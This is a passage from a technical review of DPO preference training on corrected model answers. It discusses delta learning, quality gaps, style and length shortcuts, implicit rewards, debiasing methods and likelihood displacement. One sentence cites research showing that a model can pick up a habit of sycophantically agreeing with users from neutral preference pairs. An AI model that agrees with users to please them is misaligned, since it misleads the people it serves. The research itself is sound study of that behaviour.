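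The experiment also doesn't show how small an edit should be. It compares only fairly heavy revisions with fresh answers, so it gives no reason to expect that one-word edits would do better still. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that some answers are hard to improve with small changes, and they suggest building versions of the dataset with increasingly heavy revisions to find the best level. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading is that a reviser should change as much as the fault requires and no more, which means one word for a wrong date but may mean most of the text for an answer built on a mistaken premise.

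### Two weak responses with a gap between them

GPT-4-turbo was a stronger model than Llama, so its revisions could be better than the answers Llama usually writes. The second question is whether they needed to be. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that if the chosen responses in a dataset rate 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, a model whose responses usually rate 9 may get worse by making the chosen ones more likely.

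In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from the gap, or delta, between two responses, even when neither is better than the model's own. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The first used UltraFeedback with every response removed that came from a model about as strong as the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or stronger. The second used both Llama models' responses to 50,000 prompts. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

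| Training of the 8B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on UltraFeedback's weak chosen responses | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

On the same weak responses, SFT lowered the score by nearly eight points, while DPO raised it slightly. In the second test, every chosen response was the 8B model's own output, so none was better than what the model already produced. Reversing the labels turned the gain into a loss, so the direction of the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered. The two gains were only 0.6 and 0.4 points. A separate experiment with bold headings shows that DPO can also push a model far beyond anything in the pairs, with unwelcome results.

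Geng and colleagues show why this can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a random vector, and its true label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The student being trained and two teachers are also vectors, and the error rate of each is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of its angle to $\theta^*$. The better teacher's label $y_c$ is the chosen response and the weaker teacher's label $y_r$ the rejected one. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes the term that depends on the student:

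$$\nabla_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big] = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

Averaged over all inputs, the push is proportional to the difference between the teachers' directions, each scaled to length one. Its component along $\theta^*$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_c - \alpha_r}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are poor. A student that is right 80% of the time can learn from teachers that are right 67% and 60% of the time.

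The push also has a sideways component that comes from the teachers' errors, and it does damage if it lines up with the student's own errors. This rarely happens when the directions are random, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Geng and colleagues prove that the student then improves with high probability if training stops in time. But language models learn from similar text and share many misconceptions, so their errors don't point in random directions. A mistake that both teachers make cancels out, but if the student and the better teacher both date the canal to 1859 while the weaker teacher names years at random, the pairs will make the student more certain of 1859.

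To test the idea at scale, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The original data contains responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. The replacement data uses a small model's responses as chosen and responses from an even smaller model in the same family as rejected, with no judge. Before DPO, Tülu 3 averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks.

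| Pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various models | 63.0 |

The 3B-over-1.5B pairs matched the original data. However, Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where Tülu 3 started at 31.2, and it was also ahead on six of the other ten. On the four benchmarks where Qwen was behind, Tülu 3 gained 2.1, 7.3, 0.2 and 0.8 points, about 15% of the total improvement. Most of the gain therefore came on skills where a better model wrote the chosen responses, as in ordinary distillation. GSM8K still gives some evidence of learning beyond the teacher. On its grade-school math problems, Tülu 3 rose from 76.0 to 83.4 after training, while Qwen scores 77.7.

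Geng and colleagues tested the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses separately from the quality of the chosen response. They built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always with the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off.

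Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is well below Tülu 3's own level, gave smaller gains than their gap would predict. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as Tülu 3, still better ones added little. In their account, the chosen response must be roughly as good as what the model already writes, and above that threshold the gap matters more than further improvement in the chosen response. For each model that wrote chosen responses, the comparison uses the rejected responses that gave the best result, so an average pairing would do worse.

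Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu 3 worse. They paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B and 14B models, so both responses in each pair were much better than Tülu 3's own. Geng and colleagues saw the probability of both responses fall during training and suggest that Tülu 3 was learning to avoid good behaviour.

### A very weak rejected side in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* applies the same idea to a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It first tried further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, then paired the same responses with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

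| Model or training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 before this stage | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

SFT lowered the score on every benchmark, although the model that wrote the responses scored 13 points higher than Olmo 3. The developers suspect that the new responses were weaker than the ones Olmo 3 had already learned from. If so, a model's benchmark score is a poor way to judge whether its responses are suitable for SFT. DPO raised scores most on competition mathematics, from 58.8 to 66.3 on AIME 2025, but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

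The developers used such a weak model to create a deliberate contrast between the responses in each pair. In earlier Olmo and Tülu recipes, a judge found that contrast by comparing responses from a varied pool of models. Few open models publish their reasoning, so such a pool was hard to assemble, and a judge cannot find a useful difference among responses that are all about equally good. But the experiment used only one model to generate the rejected responses, so it doesn't show that a response from, say, a 4B model would have worked less well.

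When the original and the correction come from different models, they also reflect the other differences between those models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a model can pick up a habit of agreeing with users from pairs with neutral content.

### Better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues started from the same model as Geng and colleagues, the SFT version of Tülu 3, but reached a different conclusion. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked the responses with a reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained on different combinations of these responses.

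| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from high quality to worst added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. Improving the chosen response from low quality to best added 10.7 points when the rejected response was always the worst. Some of that larger gain may come from the wider quality gap between the two responses, since improving the chosen response also widens the gap. But the gap is probably not all that matters, because best/high pairs (chosen/rejected) did better on AlpacaEval 2 than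 high/worst pairs, which should have a larger gap.

A smaller experiment with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 showed the same pattern on AlpacaEval 2, but every combination it tested lowered the IFEval score.

Pan and colleagues also varied quality and gap separately. In the next table, both are measured by reward-model scores, which have no fixed scale.

| Comparison | Change in the pairs | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
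|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, gap about 3.5 | Quality up 2.17 | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, gap about 1.4 | Quality up 3.03 | 7.1 |
| Same chosen responses, worse rejected ones | Gap up 1.62 | 1.4 |
| The same test with somewhat weaker chosen responses | Gap up 3.17 | 0.8 |

Each one-unit increase in the reward of the chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each one-unit increase in the gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 0.3 to 0.9. Pan and colleagues report another comparison, in which a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but it mixes the two effects. Quality was supposedly held constant, yet the chosen responses in the wide-gap sets were better by 0.58 and 1.44 units. The last two rows of the table give a fair comparison.

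Both papers thus find that a wider gap stops helping much beyond some point. They disagree about whether better chosen responses stop helping too.

### Whether a threshold explains the disagreement

In Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, improving the chosen response from low to medium, medium to high and high to best added 0.9, 4.2 and 5.6 points. If the threshold that Geng and colleagues describe were the whole explanation, further improvement would make little difference once the chosen response reached Tülu 3's own level. The threshold could fit these results only if even the "high" responses were worse than Tülu 3's own.

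That is possible, since UltraFeedback dates from 2023 and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of its winning responses come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues don't report how the same reward model scores Tülu 3's own answers, which would place them on the scale. Their results do support the other half of the hypothesis. Training on the low/worst pairs doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, so a model can learn something from pairs of weak responses.

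The choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 is one of the 11 tests that Geng and colleagues average, so a gain of 8.7 points on it would raise their average by only 0.8, which could easily look like a plateau. In the experiment that varied quality at a fixed gap, GSM8K scores rose by only 0.7 and 2.8 points. The reward model may also favour the same features as AlpacaEval's judge. Selecting chosen responses by reward would then raise the AlpacaEval score more than it raises ability.

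A small gap also means something different in the two papers. Pan and colleagues scored every response, so even in a small-gap pair the chosen response had the higher score. Geng and colleagues labelled pairs by model size, so a small average gap means that many labels are wrong. If the quality difference between two models' responses varies across prompts with a standard deviation of one point, the larger model's response is better in 71% of pairs when the average gap is 0.55 points, but in only 54% when it is 0.1. This may partly explain why the 72B-over-32B pairs failed while the best/high pairs worked. The minimum gap of 0.55 is therefore not an argument against small corrections, because a verified change from 1859 to 1869 has the right label even if nothing else changes.

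If the original response is fixed, improving the correction raises the quality of the chosen response and widens the gap between the two by the same amount, so both papers would recommend it. They differ only on making the rejected response worse, which a developer who uses the model's own mistakes doesn't need to do. Pan and colleagues found that using the model's own responses as the rejected ones helped. Mixing in 10% of such data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

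The threshold still matters when the original is worse than the model's usual answer to the same prompt, which is often the case. If the model usually writes answers worth 8 out of 10, and a reviser fixes the worst fault in an answer worth 4, the correction may be worth 6. DPO then raises the probability of a response that is better than the original but below the model's normal standard. Comparing the correction with a few fresh samples from the model, as well as with the original, would catch this.

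### What the gap consists of

You can't tell from an average quality score which differences a model learns from. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this for mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B, which already solved about 71% of the test problems.

The first experiment again compared weak and strong data. One set paired correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The other used solutions from the 7B version of a model called s1 as chosen and solutions from its 3B version as rejected, without checking any answers. DPO improved Nemotron by a similar amount with either set. SFT on the chosen solutions helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made Nemotron worse when they came from s1.

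Next, they kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected responses and took the chosen responses from increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on other sciences and on programming rose steadily. Improving the chosen responses again widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected, so the result fits the findings of both Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues.

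Lee and colleagues used a 4B Nemotron model to generate solutions to 3,500 problems, then built four sets of preference pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Surprisingly, all four sets improved the mathematics score, even the last, which rewards the wrong answer. The score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% (incorrect over incorrect) and 73.0% (correct over incorrect).

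Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and less in the final answer. That explanation fits the reversed pairs, which prefer an incorrect solution to a correct one, poorly, since solutions that reach a wrong answer probably contain worse reasoning on average. The DPO gradient raises another difficulty. At the first training step every margin is zero, so swapping the two responses in a pair exactly reverses the pair's gradient. The correct-over-incorrect and incorrect-over-correct sets come from the same problems and the same model, so their average gradients should start out nearly opposite. Over a short stretch of training, if one set raises the score, the other should lower it by about as much. If both raise it, much of the improvement probably comes from chance or from something that doesn't depend on the labels, such as a change in the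 length of the reasoning. When Geng and colleagues trained on reversed pairs, the score did fall.

The finding therefore does not justify skipping the check that a correction is right. Two long solutions to a problem differ in hundreds of places, and the final answer is a small part of each. But in a minimal correction of a date, the date is almost the only difference, so a wrong label would train the model towards the wrong year.

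Lee and colleagues also tested whether a developer can select the most useful pairs. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether it used the problem's facts correctly, made arithmetic errors or went off topic. For each quality, the researchers trained on the pairs whose two solutions differed most in that rating. With 5,000 of the 16,500 pairs, accuracy on hard problems stayed within 0.65 percentage points of the full set's 60%. The most consistently useful quality for selecting pairs was step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the one before.

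These were also independent solutions, from a 32B and a 3B model. The corresponding test for repaired solutions would be to rate the original and the repair on the same quality and keep the pairs where it improved most. This would rank a repair that fixes the faulty step above one that changes only the final number.

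## Learning the style of the correction instead of its content

Suppose a reviser who often writes "for example" corrects 10,000 of a model's answers, each with a different factual mistake. Only one pair corrects 1859 to 1869, but in thousands of pairs the correction contains "for example" and the original does not. Each of these pairs pushes the model towards a different fact but the same phrase, so the pushes towards the phrase add up across the dataset. DPO can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by teaching the model to write like the reviser, even if the model still gives wrong dates.

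The phrase is a *shortcut feature*, a property that predicts which response is chosen but isn't what makes it better. Other common shortcut features are length, bullet points, bold type and stock opening lines. When both responses are sampled from one model, its habits appear in chosen and rejected responses alike. But in a correction set, the reviser writes every chosen response and the model writes every rejected one, so any difference in how they write predicts the label.

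Learning the reviser's style also reduces how much the model learns about content. If the reviser's habits alone produce a margin of 3, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the pair pushes the model towards the right date about a tenth as strongly as at first.

### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure a shortcut by how often someone could pick out the chosen response from that feature alone. The guesser picks the response that contains the phrase and tosses a coin if both or neither contain it. If the phrase appears in a share $p_w$ of the chosen responses and $p_l$ of the rejected ones, then

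$$\text{guessing accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

The absolute value covers phrases that are more common in the originals, where the guesser picks the response without the phrase.

Their proof assumes that the two responses are independent, which is false for a correction and its original, but the formula depends only on the two rates. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the phrase, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The guesser is right in the first group, wrong in the second and right half the time in the rest, so its accuracy is $a + (1-a-b)/2$, or $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$. Pairs in which both responses have the phrase add equally to both rates, so $a - b = p_w - p_l$ however closely the correction follows the original.

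If "for example" appears in 50% of the originals and 90% of the corrections, guessing accuracy is 70%.

An overall figure can hide a shortcut, because the model can learn different habits for different kinds of prompt. Suppose half of the originals for each kind of question use bullet points, and the reviser raises that share to 90% on how-to questions and cuts it to 10% on factual ones. If the two kinds are equally common, half of the corrections also use bullet points. Guessing which response is the correction from bullet points alone is then 50% accurate overall, but 70% accurate within each kind of question.

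To see what DPO does with such a habit, assume that responses differ only in whether they contain the phrase, so the model learns only the odds of using it. At the first step, every pair has a weight of one half, and pairs in which both or neither response has the phrase contribute nothing. The push on the log-odds is then $\beta(a-b)/2$, which is beta times the amount by which guessing accuracy exceeds one half. Any difference between the two rates therefore changes the model from the first step.

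The end point depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$ and not just on the difference between them. It follows from the ratio form of the DPO optimum:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the responses are drawn independently, $a$ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and $b$ is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a ratio of 9. Suppose the reference model uses the phrase half of the time, so its odds are 1. With beta at 1, the trained model uses the phrase in 90% of its responses, exactly as often as the reviser. With beta at 0.5, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are over three billion to one.

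A real reviser may well add the phrase often and never remove it, so that $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is zero. The rates are still 50% and 90%, and guessing accuracy is still 70%, but the ratio is infinite and no finite optimum exists. Only the learning rate and the length of training then limit how strongly the model learns to use the phrase. In a real network, the parameters that affect one phrase also affect everything else, so these percentages show which way training pushes the model and how hard, but don't predict how often a trained model would use the phrase.

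Collecting more pairs from the same reviser doesn't stop the model from learning the style of the corrections instead of their content. According to Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, reliance on shortcuts persists even with unlimited data, because it comes from the distribution of the pairs. They also describe a less direct way to learn a shortcut, in which the model comes to favor a feature because it tends to accompany a real improvement. For example, if the corrections that add missing steps also use numbered lists, the model may learn to write numbered lists.

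### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues tested preference pairs in which the shortcut is the only difference that matters. They built responses with a set number of bold headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three headings over those with two. They then counted the headings in the model's answers to new prompts.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
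| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three over three | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs that preferred a response with three headings to one with two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in the training data had more than three. The response with more headings won every time, so the loss had no finite optimum, and the pairs pushed the model towards more headings without setting a limit. SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples, but not reliably. Training on responses with nine headings produced an average of 24.6.

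In the last row, where both responses had three headings, the count barely changed, so matching a feature across the two sides of a pair can keep training from shifting it.

### Pairs from two fixed models

Real datasets aren't built around headings, so Curci and colleagues looked for shortcuts in ordinary data. They started from a preference dataset designed for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from two models in the same family, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. These pairs resemble corrections in one respect, since the chosen responses all come from one source and the rejected ones from another.

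The table shows how the chosen and rejected responses differed in length. The last column is the average gain from DPO, in percentage points, across seven benchmarks and four trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median extra characters | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
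| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | 1.0 |

Length alone would identify the chosen response in more than 80% of the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs. Length is almost useless for the OLMo 2 pairs, but those pairs still produced much smaller gains than the judged data.

Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to GSM8K problems using only eleven formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the marker before the final answer. The features excluded length and carried no information about the arithmetic. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models.

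They argue that a marker the task really requires would appear in both responses in a pair and so wouldn't help tell them apart. That doesn't follow if the smaller model often omits the marker, because its absence is then a real fault. But a solution to a grade-school problem hardly ever needs bold text or bullet points to be correct.

The training logs fit the same explanation. The share of pairs with a positive margin was about 27% higher with two fixed models than with the judged data, but the benchmark gains were smaller. The models also began to degrade after less training on the fixed pairs, and higher learning rates could leave them worse than before DPO. Accuracy on a correction set that climbs quickly to near 100% is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut.

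This doesn't prove that style caused the smaller gains. A judge chose the labels in the judged data, so those labels may simply have been better. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove the style features and retrain, so they tested the idea indirectly. They drew responses from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, and built pairs by always treating the higher-tier response as the preferred one. The average gain was 1.0 points, compared with 0.4 for the average pair of fixed models, and three of the four trained models improved.

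This is at most a partial solution. The best fixed pair, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, did about as well as the nine models. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, and two of the four trained models did worse on the other six benchmarks than with the average fixed pair. IFEval was also one of the three tests that Curci and colleagues used to sort the models into tiers, so the gain may come as much from better labels for following instructions as from a greater variety of styles.

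### Length

Length is the shortcut researchers know best. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies the spread of one rhetorical device through research papers, notes that developers find and correct such features one at a time, and that corrections for length exist for both reward models and preference losses. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them. Revisers also often have to add text to supply a missing fact or warning. The model can then learn to add text whether or not anything is missing, and this habit can grow over repeated rounds of training.

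Olmo 3 reports this problem for the version of the model that answers without long reasoning. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, both when a GPT judge picked the responses and when they came from a strong and a weak model. Models trained on such pairs became much wordier. For general chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

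Right after DPO, length control lowered scores on tests that reward long answers, particularly mathematics, although the developers almost always preferred the more concise model when they read its answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with length control improved more steadily and ended up better. The developers suggest that this is because reinforcement learning capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more useful work into that limit. They would have rejected length control if they had judged it only by benchmark scores right after DPO.

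### Why DPO leans on wording

DPO may also be unusually prone to learning surface features. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an ordinary reward model, using the same language models, data and loss. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the hidden representation, a vector the network produces after reading the whole response. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO's implicit reward is instead a sum over the probabilities of particular tokens.

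In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. After training, ordinary reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases, such as different ways of saying yes, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards favor paraphrases of the rejected responses over paraphrases of the chosen ones.

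The explanation lies in how tokens compete. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a chosen response changes the implicit reward of another response, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. The change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each pair counts in proportion to how similar the hidden representations of the two preceding texts are, multiplied by a coefficient. For a token $u$ in the other response and a token $v$ in the chosen one, with preceding texts $c_u$ and $c_v$, the coefficient is

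$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[u = v] - \pi(u \mid c_v) - \pi(v \mid c_u) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid c_u)\,\pi(t \mid c_v)$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "The Suez Canal was", and that the model gives "opened" and "inaugurated" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly over many other words. The last term is then about 0.32. If the correction says "opened", the coefficient for "opened" is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52, and for "inaugurated" it is −0.48. Raising the probability of one word takes it from the words that could have stood in the same place, and those are often synonyms.

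In more realistic tests, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The ordinary reward models ranked 75% of new pairs correctly, compared with 65% for the implicit rewards. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, accuracy was 67% and 60%. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit rewards were more accurate, with 72% against 62%.

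These experiments measure how well a model ranks responses, not what it writes after training. Factual corrections may be affected less than the yes-or-no answers, because "1869" appears in almost any wording of the right answer and the coefficient for a matching token is positive. The risk is greater for corrections of reasoning or tone, where a good paraphrase may share few words with the reviser's version. Pairing an original with two or three differently worded corrections would spread the training signal over more wordings, although Razin and colleagues did not test this.

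### Reducing the influence of style

**A style-only classifier.** The easiest precaution is to repeat Curci and colleagues' test before DPO training. A developer counts simple features in each response, such as its length, lists, bold text and most common phrases, and trains a small classifier to pick the correction from these counts alone. All responses to the same prompt must stay together in either the classifier's training data or its test data, as in the original test, and it makes sense to run the test separately for each kind of prompt. An accuracy near 50% is reassuring. If it is high, the developer should deal with the features the classifier relies on.

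The test only covers the features someone chose to count. It also can't distinguish a habit from an improvement, since a reviser may have had good reason to turn a confusing paragraph into a numbered list. Counting the same features in the trained model's answers is therefore useful too. If "for example" is more common there than in the corrections, the model has exaggerated the reviser's use of the phrase.

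Using several revisers helps only with habits they don't share. If one of four revisers uses the phrase in 90% of corrections and the other three use it in 50%, as often as the model does, the average rate is 60%. The accuracy of guessing which response is the correction from the phrase alone then falls from 70% to 55%. In the simplified setting with independent responses and beta at 0.5, the model would end up using the phrase 69% of the time instead of 98.8%. If all four revisers write longer answers than the model, length predicts the label as well as it did with one reviser.

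In Curci and colleagues' experiment, the middle tier of the nine models supplied chosen responses in some pairs and rejected ones in others, which made style a less reliable sign of the chosen response. Revisers, however, write only chosen responses. A developer could put their style on both sides by asking them to rewrite the original as well, with its mistake left in, but the rejected response would then no longer be the model's own output.

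**Length matching.** A cap like the one in Olmo 3 limits the size of the length difference but not its direction. If every correction is 60 tokens longer than its original, all the pairs pass a 100-token limit and length still predicts the label perfectly. Removing this shortcut requires corrections that are shorter than their originals about as often as they are longer. One way to get this balance is to ask revisers to cut padding as well as add facts. Another is to discard some of the pairs with longer corrections, but that may remove the pairs in which the original left something out.

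**Length-normalised loss.** Curci and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. When the correction is longer, the ordinary loss lets a model widen the margin without learning anything about content. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, the total rises by 30 for a 300-token correction and by 10 for a 100-token original, so with beta at 0.1 the margin grows by 2. With per-token averages, the margin doesn't grow. But the corrections are longer, so the model can still learn to write long answers. The models trained on Qwen3 and Gemma pairs gained little even with this loss.

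For light edits, the gradient terms for a shared opening such as "The Suez Canal opened in" no longer cancel under the normalised loss. If the correction has 26 tokens and the original 20, each token counts for 1/26 in the correction and 1/20 in the original. The loss then pushes down the probability of each token in the shared opening, with about a quarter of the weight it gives to each token of the original.

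**Edits that preserve style.** A reviser that changes only the wrong words adds little of its own style, so a clear instruction to keep the model's wording should prevent much of the problem. It won't prevent all of it, as GPT-4-turbo's heavy CLAIR revisions show.

When a fault does call for new text, a developer can give the model the missing fact and have it write the correction itself. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, offer indirect evidence on whether this would keep a reviser's style out. They trained small student models to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher that had been told to reason in Spanish. Students trained on the teacher's text switched to Spanish almost completely. Students trained on their own text also switched, unless the loss was reverse KL, which mainly penalises tokens that are likely under the student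 but unlikely under the teacher. This was distillation, not DPO, so it shows only that a model can pick up another model's style while training on its own text if the training signal comes from that other model.

**Ties.** Moya and colleagues add *ties* to the data, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style, with the label assigned at random. For corrections, a tie could consist of the reviser's text and a version with the same facts in the model's usual style. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie with margin $m$ is

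$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is smallest when the margin is zero, so training on ties pulls the model back to its original balance between the two styles. A tie whose margin is already zero has no effect, so Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then pick the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which only requires calculating log-probabilities. Ties selected this way reduced reliance on style as much as a larger number chosen at random. However, someone must still produce rewrites that change the style without changing the content, and ties only counteract the differences that those rewrites contain.

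**Reversing the pairs that differ only in style.** A correction set may already contain pairs that differ only in style if the reviser rewrote correct answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied an extreme case. They trained a model on new documents and then used DPO with the reference answer to each question as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, and ordinary DPO did not improve the model's accuracy.

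Dropping those pairs would not be enough, because the remaining ones still favour the style of the reference answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead used a judge to find the pairs in which both answers were right, reversed their labels and gave them a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual error. If 100 of 300 pairs contain an error, $p$ is one third and $w$ is one half. The 100 pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total weight of 100, and the 200 reversed pairs push it away with a total weight of 200 × ½ = 100. The two cancel, while the factual signal survives because the reversed pairs contain no factual difference. With this change accuracy did improve, and on a test of facts that change over time the model answered 98.2% of questions correctly.

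The cancellation is exact only at the first training step, and only if the style difference between the reference answers and the model's answers is the same in every pair. Corrections written by several revisers would break the second condition. The method also needs a judge that can tell a style change from a factual one. Reversing most of the pairs also lowered the probability of the way the reference answers ended, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed this by excluding the end-of-response token from the loss.

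## When training makes the correction itself less likely

DPO reduces its loss by widening the margin, which can happen while both responses become less likely. The table shows two possible outcomes of training on the Suez Canal pair, with beta at 0.1.

| Stage | Log-probability of correction | Log-probability of original | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0.693 |
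| After training, correction rises | −36 | −40 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| After training, correction falls | −46 | −50 | 1.4 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the correction's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 and the original's is 0.1 × (−20) = −2.0, so the margin is 1.4. This is a success by DPO's measure. The correction is now 55 times as likely as the original, but it is also about 400 times less likely than before training. A developer who logs only the loss, the margin and the accuracy can't tell this outcome from the one in the row above.

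The probability of the chosen responses can fall while the loss improves. Several groups had noticed this before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it *likelihood displacement* and gave the first full account of its causes.

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when the original and corrected responses both become less likely, other responses become more likely. The effect on accuracy depends on which ones. If "It opened in 1869" becomes more likely, the model may give the right date more often even though the exact correction is rarer. If "The Suez Canal opened in 1879" does, training has replaced one wrong date with another. Razin and colleagues call the first case benign and the second catastrophic. The log-probabilities of the training pairs don't distinguish the two cases, but sampling 50 answers to the prompt and counting the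 dates would.

### Why corrections are exposed

Both Suez answers begin with "The Suez Canal opened in". The probability of these five words cancels in the DPO loss, so it could fall by any amount without changing the loss. This might account for the correction's entire fall of 6 in the last row of the table. The model would then rarely write these words, but when it did, it would be as likely as before to continue with the right date.

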